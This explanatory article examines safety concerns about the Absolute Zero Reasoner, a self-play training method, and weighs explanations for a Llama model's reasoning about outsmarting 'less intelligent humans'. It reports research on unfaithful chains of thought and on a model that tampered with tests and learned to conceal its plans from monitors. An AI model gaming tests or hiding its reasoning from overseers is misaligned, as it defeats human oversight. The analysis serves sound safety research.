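# Safety concerns about the Absolute Zero Reasoner, an AI system that sets its own training tasks

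## What is the Absolute Zero Reasoner and how does it teach itself?

The Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR) is a method for training a language model on programming puzzles that the model itself writes and then solves. A Python program checks both the puzzles and the answers. Researchers at Tsinghua University, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and Pennsylvania State University released it in May 2025. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) use the name in *Absolute Zero* for both the method and the models they trained with it.

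No person picks the problems that an AZR model practises on. This is the method's main attraction and the source of most of the safety concerns. Zhao and colleagues wrote that they had not addressed how to manage such a system safely, and they reported several worrying passages in one model's reasoning, which they called the "uh-oh moment". Press coverage in January 2026 added warnings about model collapse (a loss of quality in models that train on their own output), bias and loss of oversight. How serious these concerns are depends largely on how the training works.

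### Base models and checkable rewards

Every AZR model starts as a base model, a neural network trained to predict text but not yet trained for any particular purpose. A base model can often continue a half-written program or proof correctly, because people have written many programs and proofs. It is less reliable at working through an unfamiliar problem to a definite answer.

To improve on that, developers train the model further. They can have it imitate worked solutions, which people or stronger models must first write. Or they can use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a scoring rule gives the answer a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final number matches the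 answer key or the program passes its tests. The model usually writes a chain of thought first, which is text in which it reasons towards the answer. The check doesn't cover this text, so odd or unpleasant reasoning that leads to the right answer gets the same reward as sensible reasoning.

RLVR still needs a supply of questions. Zhao and colleagues compared their system with others, including SimpleRL-Zoo, which trained on 8,500 maths problems with answers, and Open-Reasoner-Zero, which trained on 57,000 maths and science problems. The researchers argue that experts cannot keep writing such collections at the scale training will demand. They also suggest, more speculatively, that a system more capable than people might have little to learn from problems people set.

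Their remedy is self-play, in which a model trains on tasks or against opponents that it supplies itself. The best-known precedent is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. The rules of chess determine who has won, but a model that makes up its own puzzles needs another way to determine the right answers. AZR uses the Python interpreter for this.

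### One training step

Under different prompts, the same model acts as a proposer, which invents tasks, and a solver, which answers them. Both roles share one set of parameters, so what the model learns in one role can change how it behaves in the other.

Each training step begins with the model proposing a task. The prompt names a type of task, gives six example puzzles and includes an instruction to write something different. The examples are drawn at random from the task buffer, a growing store of valid past tasks. The buffer starts out empty, so Zhao and colleagues supplied one program, the identity function, which returns whatever input it receives. The base model then wrote more puzzles until the buffer held four batches' worth, with no learning during this phase. Zhao and colleagues say the base model could have started without that example.

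The code executor, a Python program that runs whatever the proposer has written, then validates the proposal with three tests. The proposed program must run on the proposed input without an error and return something. It must not use forbidden modules, which include `random`, `subprocess` and `datetime`. It must also give the same output when the executor runs it a second time, since an answer that changes between runs can't be checked. These tests have gaps, which matter for the question of cheating. If the proposal passes, the output becomes the answer key and the task goes into the buffer, whether or not it turns out to be useful.

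The model then switches to the solver's prompt and attempts the new tasks, each with one part missing. If the proposer has produced too few valid tasks to fill the batch, the system adds older ones from the buffer. The executor checks each answer by running code and comparing values, so a correct set or fraction counts as correct even if it is written differently.

Last, a single update changes the parameters on the strength of both roles' rewards. The size and direction of the change depend on how each reward compares with others of its kind. There are three task types and two roles, hence six groups, and within each group the algorithm computes

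A = (r − μ) / σ

where r is the reward for one response and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. A positive A makes the response more probable, a negative A less. The separate groups are there because a reward of 0.5 might be excellent for a proposer and poor for a solver on easy problems. Zhao and colleagues call this variant Task-Relative REINFORCE++. Each update draws on 64 items for each of the six groups, and their listed settings allow for 500 updates.

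AZR does not use a KL penalty, which many reinforcement learning recipes subtract to keep the trained model close to the base model it started from. The penalty grows as the two models' output probabilities move apart, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. AZR's algorithm does limit how far a single update can move the model, but many small moves can add up, and nothing in the objective pulls the model back towards the base model's way of writing.

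### One program, three puzzles

Every AZR task concerns a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. The solver sees part of this and has to supply the rest. Take a small function:

```python
def f(numbers):
    evens = [n for n in numbers if n % 2 == 0]
    return sum(evens) * len(numbers)
```

It adds up the even numbers in a list and multiplies the total by the length of the whole list. For the input `[3, 4, 6]`, the even numbers sum to 10 and the list has three entries, so the output is 30.

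In a deduction task, the solver sees the function and the input `[3, 4, 6]`. It cannot run the code, so it has to predict the output by tracing the steps, and the only correct answer is 30.

An abduction task gives the solver the function and the output, 30, and the solver must find an input that produces it. The proposer's input was `[3, 4, 6]`, but `[30]` and `[1, 10, 5]` also produce 30. The executor therefore runs the function on the solver's input and checks only whether it returns 30. Models tend to approach these tasks by trial and error, and Zhao and colleagues found that the solver's answers grew longest on them during training.

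Induction runs the other way: the solver has to write the function. The proposer does not invent a new program for this. It receives one from the buffer, produces ten inputs for it and adds a message with a hint, such as "add up some of the numbers, then scale by the length of the list". Python computes the ten outputs. The solver sees the message and five of the pairs, perhaps these:

| Input | Output |
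|---|---|
| `[2]` | 2 |
| `[1, 2]` | 4 |
| `[5, 5]` | 0 |
| `[3, 4, 6]` | 30 |
| `[8, 1, 1, 1]` | 32 |

A solver that overlooked the restriction to even numbers would write a function that returns 6 for `[1, 2]`, which would fail the check. The executor also tests the function on the five pairs that the solver never saw, to guard against a program that only lists the five known inputs with their outputs and has no rule for anything else.

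All three task types seem to contribute. When Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on deduction alone, it averaged 32.0 on maths benchmarks, compared with 38.4 when trained on all three.

### What the two roles earn

The solver receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for an answer that breaks the format. The format is a template from DeepSeek's R1 model, with one pair of tags around the reasoning and another around the answer.

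The proposer's reward is more interesting, because it decides what sort of curriculum (the sequence of tasks a model trains on) the system drifts towards. Zhao and colleagues call it a learnability reward. For each valid new task the solver makes eight attempts. If s is the share that succeed, then

- the reward is 0 when s = 0 or s = 1;
- otherwise the reward is 1 − s.

A task that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts earns the proposer 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. One success in eight earns 0.875, the most any task can earn, and seven successes earn 0.125. A task earns nothing if the solver gets it right every time or never gets it right. If a proposal fails validation, it counts as a format error and the proposer loses a full point, so an invalid task scores worse than a valid one that the solver never gets right.

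The reasoning behind the two zeros is that a model learns little from problems it always solves or never solves. Zhao and colleagues describe the result as favouring tasks of "moderate difficulty". The formula leans harder than that phrase suggests, as a short calculation shows. Suppose the solver's true chance of success on a task is p. If the reward were always 1 − s, its average would be 1 − p. The rule for s = 1 changes nothing, since 1 − s is zero there anyway. The rule for s = 0 takes away a reward of 1 whenever all eight attempts fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^8. The expected reward is therefore

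(1 − p) − (1 − p)^8.

The proposer's average reward peaks at about 0.65, where (1 − p)^7 = 1/8 and p is about 26%, so the proposer does best by writing tasks that the solver fails roughly three times out of four. The average reward is about 0.50 for a task that the solver gets right half the time, 0.47 for one with a 10% success rate, and 0.10 for one with a 90% success rate.

If p were known exactly, the formula would favour tasks that are almost impossible, because 1 − p rises as p falls towards zero. But eight attempts cannot distinguish a very small chance of success from none, so the proposer has to set somewhat easier tasks. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the same analysis for a rescaled version of this reward and puts the optimal p at around 0.2.

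AZR's preference for harder tasks is a design choice that self-play does not require. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) extends self-play to long tasks in simulated households and phone-style apps, and the difficulty part of its proposer's reward is highest when the solver succeeds exactly half the time.

It is less clear whether a proposer learns to hit its target. Wei and colleagues rewarded their proposer just for producing valid tasks, regardless of difficulty, and the solver ended up almost as good. They suspect that a success rate based on a handful of attempts is too noisy for the proposer to learn much from. Zhao and colleagues did find that one role's reward often fell as the other's rose, though they call this only mildly adversarial.

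### What "zero data" means

The "Zero Data" in the subtitle of *Absolute Zero* refers to one stage of training, in which the researchers gave the model no human-written problems, answers or worked solutions except a one-line identity function. People supplied everything used before that stage and a fair amount of what was used within it.

Several programmers discussing the paper online objected to the name "absolute zero", because the process starts from a language model already trained on much of the internet, including plenty of discussion of deliberately obscure code. They are right about the name, but the objection doesn't apply to the narrower claim that further improvement needed no more human-written problems, as some of the critics acknowledged. The wording of the abstract has since moved slightly towards the critics' position. In the October 2025 version, the model learns "without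 relying on any external data". In the conference version, Zhao and colleagues write that it learns "without relying on any external human or distillation data", where distillation means training on another model's output. A later sentence in the conference abstract still describes the system as "trained entirely without external data".

The prompts are a second human contribution, and probably the more important one for the safety questions. Zhao and colleagues wrote long instructions telling the proposer to write code that requires "deep algorithmic reasoning". They described the exercise as an I.Q. test for a "test subject" and suggested ingredients such as trees, heaps, recursion and dynamic programming. People also chose the three task types, the reward formula and the list of forbidden modules, so the model sets its own problems within limits that people designed. The tone of the prompts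 is relevant to interpreting the "uh-oh moment".

In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues filled the starting buffer with problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. Coding scores were higher early on but levelled off at about the same point as without these problems, and maths scores were lower. This is some evidence that the loop does not need human-written problems to start from, at least for models and tasks of this kind.

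Wei and colleagues argue that "zero" self-play has a deeper limit, in that it cannot add knowledge that is in neither the model nor its environment. They imagine a person who can learn only by typing into a Python interpreter. That person could master every intricacy of Python but would still know nothing of what real software contains beyond the language itself. On this view, AZR makes a model better at using what it has already absorbed, and the training still builds on whatever the base model contains, good or bad.

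### Results, publication and successors

The method drew attention because of its benchmark scores, which are now of historical interest. Zhao and colleagues tested their models on three coding benchmarks and six maths benchmarks, and calculated the overall score as the mean of the coding average and the maths average. Training with the method raised the overall score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 7-billion-parameter Alibaba model with extra training on code, from 40.2 to 50.4. The best rival trained on curated problems, Open-Reasoner-Zero, scored 48.6. Most of the gain was in maths, where the average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although all the training puzzles were about code.

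The comparison somewhat favors AZR, since Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the plain Qwen2.5-7B rather than the coder version. AZR training raised that plain model's score from 39.8 to 46.8, still below Open-Reasoner-Zero's 48.6. AZR had a wider lead over the systems that did start from the coder model, the best of which scored 44.3. These results suggest that a model could do about as well by training on its own puzzles as on thousands of human ones, and that the starting model mattered at least as much as the source of the problems.

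Other models also improved. The coder model with 14 billion parameters gained 13.2 points, more than the 5.7 gained by the one with 3 billion. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which produced the "uh-oh moment", rose only from 16.0 to 19.2, while SimpleRL-Zoo's training on human maths problems had raised the same model to 20.5. But the plain 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 78.0 to 70.7 on HumanEval+, a test of short programming exercises.

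Other groups have since run the method, usually as a baseline for their own. *CompassPlay* (2026), which proposes a different reward for the proposer, includes three new AZR runs on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The average score rose from 46.6 to 56.9 on its three coding benchmarks and from 40.5 to 47.7 on its five maths benchmarks. That is good evidence that the improvement is real, though a run that trained only the solver achieved much of it too. *Agent0* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found no such improvement with a newer model. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 53.2 on maths with a code interpreter, and 52.6 with the same tool after AZR training. Researchers have little reason to tune a rival's method as carefully as their own, so the second result may understate what AZR can do. Still, it suggests that the large gains of 2025 do not automatically carry over to stronger base models.

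NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted *Absolute Zero* for 2025, and the researchers released their code, models and training logs.

Two later systems extend the idea. Xia and colleagues use separate models to propose and solve tasks, without an answer key. The solver attempts each task ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. This method raised the average maths score of Qwen3-8B-Base from 49.2 to 58.2. Wei and colleagues, most of them at Meta, applied self-play to real software. Their 32-billion-parameter model plants bugs in existing code and then learns to repair them. It gained 10.4 and 7.8 points on two benchmarks of real software problems.

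## What concerning reasoning did the researchers report, and what does it mean?

Llama-3.1-8B wrote the three-sentence passage behind the safety warnings at step 132 of its AZR training, as its chain of thought before proposing a puzzle. It called for an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function" that would "keep machine learning models such as Snippi guessing and your peers puzzling". The stated aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The passage ends, "This is for the brains behind the future."

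The puzzle would go to the solver, which was the same model under a different prompt, and no person would attempt it. Zhao and colleagues printed the reasoning but not the function that followed. They do not report whether that function passed validation or how often the solver answered correctly, so readers cannot tell from the paper whether the model went on to write anything unusual.

### What the researchers reported

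Zhao and colleagues mention these chains of thought in four places, and their tone varies. In the introduction, under the words "Safety alarms ringing", they write that the Llama model "occasionally" produces concerning reasoning, and they call for work on safety-aware training. In the results section, they more calmly describe the outputs as "unusual and potentially concerning" and encourage others to look into the implications. They also coin the name "uh-oh moment", presumably after the "aha moment" that DeepSeek had reported earlier in 2025, when a version of its R1 model stopped partway through a maths problem and reconsidered its approach. They write in the caption to the passage that the method "may still require oversight", and state more firmly in the limitations that it "still necessitates oversight".

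The researchers do not claim that the model had a hostile aim, and they offer no explanation of their own. The episode does not appear in the abstract of either the October 2025 version or the conference version, but the body of the October version still includes the passage and the warnings.

The researchers mention "several instances" in their discussion of limitations, but they printed only one and did not say how often such reasoning occurred. The rate depends on how many proposals they checked. At 192 proposals per update, the Llama model had written about 25,000 by step 132. Assuming "several" means five, the rate would be about one in 5,000 if they checked every proposal, or one in 100 if they checked 500.

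The researchers reported no such passages from the five Qwen models they trained. In the other odd output they printed, a solver harmlessly switched to Chinese in the middle of an English explanation. But they don't describe a systematic search in any of the models, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that the Qwen models produced no such passages. Even if Llama and Qwen do differ, one Llama run isn't enough to tell whether the cause is Llama's pretraining, its lower ability or chance.

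The released training logs should make it possible to count how often concerning reasoning appeared, but nobody appears to have published a count. The project page, *AZR Proposed Programs*, has a map of the puzzles that AZR models proposed, arranged by similarity, but the map covers only the code, not the reasoning that preceded it.

Replications have not helped much either. In *reproducing absolute zero*, Wingard describes how a team of three tried to rebuild the method in about five days. They used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and replaced open-ended Python functions with one narrow kind of problem about inverses modulo a prime number, which left the proposer little room for rhetoric. For most of the run, the model also failed to format its proposals correctly, so the solver practised on problems the team had prepared in advance. Wingard mentions no worrying reasoning and lists training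 a non-Qwen model as future work. The later AZR runs in *CompassPlay* and *Agent0* also used Qwen models. Wingard says the original training of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 60 hours on four A800 chips, so repeating the Llama run would not cost much by the field's standards.

### The prompt behind the passage

The passage looks less strange next to the instructions the model had just received. For a deduction puzzle, Zhao and colleagues asked for a new Python snippet that requires deep reasoning "to deduce the output from the input". The same words appear in the passage's first sentence, so the model was almost certainly writing a deduction puzzle.

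The instructions list difficulty and creativity among the criteria for judging a proposal. They also require the model to start with a plan for making the snippet challenging, creative and different from the examples. The passage appears where the model was supposed to write that plan.

The deduction prompt sets no upper limit on difficulty. For induction puzzles, Zhao and colleagues asked for something "challenging for the test subject, but not impossible for them to solve", but they left this out of the prompts for deduction and abduction. The learnability reward is zero for an impossible puzzle, but the prompt contains no description of the reward. A model that followed the deduction prompt literally would try to write the hardest and oddest function it could.

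The researchers also never identified the "test subject" of the supposed I.Q. test. A model might well fill in the blank with people, who usually take I.Q. tests, or with other AI systems, which developers often test with code puzzles. Framing the exercise as an intelligence test that the subject should find very hard could easily lead the model to rank the participants by intelligence.

Some of the passage has no counterpart in the prompt, whose instructions don't mention humans, machines, peers or the future. "Snippi" does not seem to be a real model. The name may come from "snippet", which appears throughout the prompt, but that is a guess.

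### Three explanations

The most mundane explanation is that the model restated its instructions in dramatic form. The passage's position, its grammar and the wording it shares with the instructions all support this. The passage opens with a command, "Design", and refers to "your peers", whereas a model announcing its own plan would more naturally write "I will" and "my peers".

The grammar also affects how to read "less intelligent humans", the phrase that caused most alarm. The first sentence names two audiences, machine learning models and "your peers", and the second seems to name the same two again as "intelligent machines" and "less intelligent humans". If so, the peers are the humans, and the text addresses a human programmer who has human colleagues to baffle. It would then be strange to read the text as an AI's declaration about humanity, but the writing is too loose to be sure.

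AZR training pushes proposers towards complicated code in any case. Zhao and colleagues found that proposals grew more complex during training. The solver's reconstructions of the proposer's functions were also slightly simpler than the originals on average, by 0.27 on a measure of how hard code is to follow. They concluded that the proposer often makes code "appear more convoluted". The convoluted, hard-to-predict function described in the Llama model's output is therefore roughly what AZR proposers normally write.

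The bravado, which restating the prompt does not explain, probably came from the model's pretraining. One programmer discussing the paper online guessed that the model had found this kind of talk in its training data. The web has plenty of coding contests, deliberately obscure programs and boastful writing about both. A base model continues a text in whatever style seems to fit, and one natural way to continue a puzzle brief is with more of the brief. Both explanations can be true, with the model taking its subject from the instructions and its tone from pretraining. That is probably the best account of the passage, although outsiders cannot search for a source because Meta has not published Llama's pretraining data.

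A Chinese-language blog post, *「Reasoning, RLVR」论文*, argues for a more alarming explanation, that the model was forming an adversarial aim. Its author reads the passage as an explicit goal of defeating humans, and therefore as a sign of power-seeking. The author also takes "less intelligent" to mean that the model would give human welfare less weight, and expects such tendencies to grow with capability unless people give feedback. The post concludes that this creates a dilemma for a method meant to work without human data, because feedback is itself human data.

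The alarming explanation is somewhat plausible, because the proposer gets more reward when the solver fails more often, up to a point. That comes close to encouraging a model to aim for puzzles that defeat whoever attempts them. But people who set cryptic crosswords also want to outwit their solvers, and nobody concludes that they don't care about the solvers' welfare. For the explanation to be right, the aim would have to carry over to situations with no puzzle to set, and the passage provides no evidence that it does. The dilemma about feedback is also less severe than the post suggests, because people already write the proposer's prompt and could reword it without supplying any training problems.

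Another observation fits poorly with the idea that the proposer was trying to win. In early experiments, Zhao and colleagues noticed that proposers sometimes left comments in their code explaining what the function did. When the researchers removed the comments to make the puzzles harder, performance dropped significantly. They suspect that the comments had been giving the solver hints, and that some of the puzzles were impossible without them. However, a proposer might leave comments out of habit, and these experiments may not have involved the Llama model.

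### How to tell them apart

The explanations lead to different expectations, and the released code would let someone check them.

| Check | Restated instructions | Imitated pretraining text | Adversarial aim from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama, same prompt | Similar passages | Similar passages | Few or none |
| Qwen models, same prompt and training | Similar passages | Depends on what Qwen's developers trained it on | Similar passages |
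| Llama as training goes on | No steady rise | No steady rise | Steady rise |
| Prompt reworded as a friendly classroom exercise | Passages vanish | Bravado gives way to a classroom tone | Passages persist |
| Llama's reasoning as solver | None | Rare | Some |

The lack of similar reports from Qwen models is weak evidence that the reasoning came from pretraining. If the prompt alone had been enough, or if AZR training reliably produced such an aim, one might expect at least one Qwen model to write something similar.

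Some evidence on the untrained model may already exist. Before training, the Llama model had to fill the starting buffer with 256 valid puzzles, using the same proposer prompts as in training. If the logs include its reasoning from this phase, someone could read it. Finding no concerning cases would be weak evidence, however. By a standard rule of thumb, when a search of n samples finds no cases, the true rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. For 256 samples that limit is about 1.2%, far above one in 5,000. Ruling out a rate of one in 5,000 would take about 15,000 samples. A small model can generate that many with little compute, and searching them for words such as "humans" and "outsmart" would eliminate most of the manual reading.

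A steady rise during training would be harder to interpret than it appears from the table. AZR's algorithm applies a response's advantage to all of its text, both the reasoning and the final puzzle. Suppose the model boasts before proposing a puzzle that the solver gets right once in eight attempts. That puzzle earns the maximum reward, and the update makes the boast more probable too, even if the boast did nothing to make the puzzle hard. AZR has no KL penalty to counteract this, so boasting could become more common during training without reflecting any aim of the model's.

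Rewording the prompt is a better test. The new version could drop the I.Q. test and ask for equally difficult puzzles for a student who will enjoy solving them. If the model still wrote about outsmarting less intelligent humans, the idea would be coming from the model rather than its instructions, either as an aim or as a habit of speech that training had reinforced.

### Do stated reasons show what drives a model?

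Knowing how closely a model's written reasoning tracks whatever produces its behaviour helps to distinguish an aim from a habit of speech. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful when it reflects the factors that led to the answer. Experiments in 2025 found that chains of thought are often unfaithful.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's choice. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained a model on tasks with deliberate loopholes in the reward. It learned to exploit the loopholes on more than 99% of prompts, but for most of the loopholes it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Because models can leave out this much,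 innocent-looking reasoning from the Qwen models would not show that their training had been harmless.

The Llama passage raises the opposite possibility, that a model writes down a reason that played no part in what it did. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found something close to this in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both, or no to both, with a plausible argument each time. They judged that GPT-4o-mini rationalised in this way on 13% of the question pairs, compared with 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, is more likely to resemble GPT-4o-mini.

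Zhao and colleagues also printed a sample of the AZR-trained Llama model's reasoning as an example of the model keeping track of variables. The puzzle used a function that checks whether its input begins with "code", and the model had to predict what the function returns for `'cookie'`. The answer is `False`. The model wrote that one variable held "codecandide", a word that appears nowhere in the program. It then wrote that the first four letters of the input were "code", that the test was satisfied "for a minute", and that the function would output `True` but `False` would come out in the end. The final answer was correct, but nearly every step towards it was wrong. Flawless reasoning would have earned no higher reward. "Codecandide" and "less intelligent humans" came from the same model in the same kind of training, so it would be odd to dismiss the first as noise and take the second as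 a statement of purpose.

Chains of thought can still be useful evidence. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reasoning that a model needs to do a task from reasoning that only accompanies it. If a model can't do a task without writing out intermediate steps, those steps have to contain real information, which makes it much harder for the model to hide what it is doing. The Llama passage contains no such steps. It includes no data structure, algorithm or trial input, and as far as anyone can tell, the model could have written the same function without it.

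Stated intentions are also more convincing when the model acts on them. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that wrote "Let's hack" in its reasoning during training on coding tasks, then tampered with the tests instead of solving the problem. The researchers could compare that model's reasoning with its code. For the Llama model, the equivalent evidence would be the missing function and any sign that the model treats people worse when it isn't setting puzzles.

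AZR's reasoning is somewhat more informative because the reward does not penalise what the reasoning says. Baker and colleagues found that when they penalised a model for openly planning to cheat, it learned to conceal the plan and often went on cheating. The Llama model had no such incentive to hide a hostile aim, though it also had no incentive to describe its aims accurately.

The most direct test would be to change the model's written reasoning and see whether its output changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did this by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes, then checking whether the final answers changed. With the Llama model, someone could keep the prompt, replace the three sentences with a plain note to write a difficult puzzle, and compare a few hundred functions written after each version. If the functions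 were equally hard, the talk of outsmarting humans had no effect on their difficulty. If they were harder after the original passage, the words had some influence, though so far only on the difficulty of a Python puzzle.

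## What did commentators warn of, and how accurate was the coverage?

Outside readers were discussing AZR within about a week of its release in May 2025, and they disagreed about the "uh-oh moment". Programmers were mostly unconcerned, while a security blogger took it seriously. When the press covered the system again in January 2026, commentators were instead debating whether a model can usefully teach itself at all, and they cited warnings from research on other systems.

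### First reactions

The comments on jonbaer's post *Absolute Zero Reasoner* on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, were mostly sceptical. One commenter saw "no way" that the Llama passage could have come from anything but the prompt. That was too confident, since the prompt's instructions don't mention machine learning models or a contest with them. The same commenter suspected that the model had been given the answer to the `'cookie'` puzzle, because the paper prints the answer beside the question. But Zhao and colleagues write that the solver of a deduction puzzle receives only the program and the input, so they probably printed the answer for readers.

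Another commenter called the paper "overhyped" and said its results were worse than simpler reinforcement learning's. The claim about results was partly right. AZR did worse than training on human-supplied problems when it started from Llama, but better when it started from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen coder model. When it started from the plain version of that Qwen model, it narrowly beat SimpleRL-Zoo but lost to Open-Reasoner-Zero.

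A third commenter had a more practical worry that models trained only on whether code runs would learn bad habits, such as poor abstractions and obscure bugs that ordinary tests miss. AZR's rewards do nothing to prevent this. The executor compares only outputs, not readability, and the proposer can get a higher reward by writing functions that are hard to follow.

The security blogger behind *Quick Cyber Thoughts* was far more alarmed, writing in mid-May that AZR could be what "all the AI safety people have been warning about". The blogger predicted that the companies with the most computing power would gain most, because AZR had helped larger models more than smaller ones, and that cautious organisations would hold back while state-backed hackers went ahead.

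The first prediction rested on three Qwen coder models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. *Agent0* later reported that AZR training gave a newer 8-billion-parameter model no gain in maths. The second prediction is plausible in terms of access, since the code is public and a 7-billion-parameter run is cheap. But a hacking group would have got a small model trained on short puzzles. The paper's benchmarks covered programming exercises and maths, so they are little guide to whether the training helps anyone attack software.

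The blogger also cited Anthropic's research on how a model's written reasoning can misrepresent what it did, and thought this made the Llama passage more worrying. That possibility also makes the passage weaker evidence that the model had a hostile aim.

This blogger and the technology site Geeky Gadgets both made the observation sound broader than it was. The blogger wrote that "AZR models" had produced the passage, but it came from one Llama model. Geeky Gadgets reported that "the AI" had made "statements about outsmarting humans and other machines", but the paper prints only one such passage.

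### Wired and the road to superintelligence

Will Knight's article about AZR appeared in Wired on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Slashdot, another forum popular with programmers, published an extract under the title *AI Models Are Starting To Learn By Asking Themselves Questions*. The extract is largely accurate. For instance, Knight wrote that the model beat "some models" trained on human-curated data, which fairly summarizes the mixed results.

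Knight wrote that the model solves its problems and then checks its work by running the code, which simplifies two points that matter for the safety debate. The solver writes a program only in induction tasks, and it never has a part in producing the answer key.

Knight also wrote that training improves the model's ability to pose problems as well as solve them. The proposer's puzzles did become more complex, but training the proposer brought only a modest benefit. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the plain 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 45.4 overall and made about four-fifths of the improvement it made when they trained both roles.

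After Knight raised the possibility of models going beyond human teaching, Zilong Zheng, one of the researchers at BIGAI, said, "Once we have that it's kind of a way to reach superintelligence." The remark is conditional, and it matches the paper, which presents the method as a step towards superhuman reasoning. The AZR models were a long way from that. The best of them solved 20% of the problems on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students.

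Knight's main caveat was that the method works only on problems whose answers are easy to check. He added that it might later extend to browsing the web or doing office chores, perhaps by having a model judge whether an agent had acted correctly. This possible extension deserves more concern than the superintelligence remark, because a model's judgement is much easier to fool than a Python interpreter. Zhao and colleagues describe learned reward models as "prone to hacking". An AZR-style system that graded its own office work would lose the interpreter's independent check, which is the best response to critics of AZR.

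### Garbage in, garbage out?

Many Slashdot commenters thought the method could not work. One titled a post "GIGO", for "garbage in, garbage out", and another wrote that "the snake starts eating its tail". A third called the approach "overfitting" and said it would only amplify the garbage. Safety came up mostly in jokes about the *Terminator* films and machines deciding to get rid of people.

Others replied that self-play was an old idea that had already worked in Go. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players, had played millions of games against itself, and the rules decided who won. One commenter argued that AZR has a similar outside test because it runs code. Another said that learning from results should work well if a system can test them, but that without a valid test the system will probably amplify garbage, because there are far more wrong answers than right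 ones.

The reply is correct about answers, because even a pointless task gets a correct one. If the proposer writes a function that reverses a word four times, Python still returns the right output, and a solver that predicts something else loses reward.

The comparison with Go is weaker for AZR's puzzles. Self-play trains a Go program on the same game that players want to win, but AZR's puzzles are useful only if the skills a model learns from them carry over to other tasks. The executor cannot check whether they do. One commenter objected that a language model has no concept of an "interesting" question. AZR's reward does not supply one, because it measures how often the solver fails, which may or may not correlate with whether a puzzle is worth solving.

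The charge of overfitting is easier to test. An overfitted model matches its training examples so closely that it does badly on anything else. The coder model made a large gain in maths after training only on code puzzles, which is hard to reconcile with overfitting.

A few scores fell, including that of the plain 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on HumanEval+, a test of 164 short programs. Llama also fell from 53.7 to 50.8 on MBPP+, a similar test with 378 problems. Each of these drops amounts to about a dozen problems, so chance could explain much of them. If they are real, the models may have lost some of their earlier abilities.

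A commenter on the same thread used the term "model collapse" for this kind of loss, in which a model fine-tuned on many new examples forgets the rest of what it learned in pretraining. Researchers usually call that catastrophic forgetting. Model collapse comes from training on model output, whereas forgetting can happen even when people wrote every training example, so the two problems need different remedies.

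### Collapse, bias and self-improving AI

Hills combines the warnings about collapse and bias in *Do AI Models Learn Best by Self-Questioning?*, an undated article on the website Villpress. Hills warns that models working from their own knowledge "without fresh input" might reinforce their own mistakes and biases, and cites no study for either claim. The article does not name AZR. It is about RLVR in general, which Hills describes as a method in which the model generates a problem, tries to solve it and checks the answer.

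That description is wrong for most RLVR, in which people or existing datasets supply the problems. In Hills's own leading example, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved from 36% to 73.6% on a maths benchmark after training on a single problem that researchers had chosen. The warning therefore fits AZR, which Hills does not discuss, better than it fits the systems in the article. Even in AZR, training can reinforce a mistake only if the mistake earns reward, and the executor rejects most wrong answers.

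Hills also reports a finding that is a bigger problem for AZR's defenders. In research from June 2025, a model improved by 21.4% when it received random rewards and by 29.1% when the rewards were accurate, so nearly three-quarters of the gain did not depend on accurate rewards. Hills concludes that part of the improvement comes from the training process itself.

If the same were true of AZR, the executor would still keep wrong answers out of the answer key, but higher benchmark scores would be poor evidence that the model had learned from the executor's feedback. Running AZR with random rewards for the solver would show how much that feedback contributes to the scores. Hills also quotes Rada Mihalcea of the University of Michigan, who urged researchers to understand these systems better before deploying them widely, and the random-reward result supports her advice.

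Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*, published on 27 January, discusses self-improvement on a larger scale and does not mention AZR. It uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for several things. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Axios about models that keep learning after their developers finish training them. Sam Altman of OpenAI had spoken of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The article also mentions AlphaZero's self-play.

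AZR is the same kind of system as AlphaZero. Its parameters change only during training, so a released AZR model does not keep learning from its users. AZR sets its own practice problems, but people choose nearly everything else, including the architecture and training algorithm, which an automated researcher might design itself.

The warnings in the article come mainly from a report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Its researchers warned that risks could become harder to detect and control if AI companies automate their own research. They argued that policymakers rely too heavily on what companies choose to disclose. They suggested better transparency and targeted reporting, but cautioned that badly designed rules could backfire. AZR is a poor example of hidden progress, because its developers published their code, models and training logs. But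 a company could use a similar method privately, and outsiders might never hear of anything like the "uh-oh moment".

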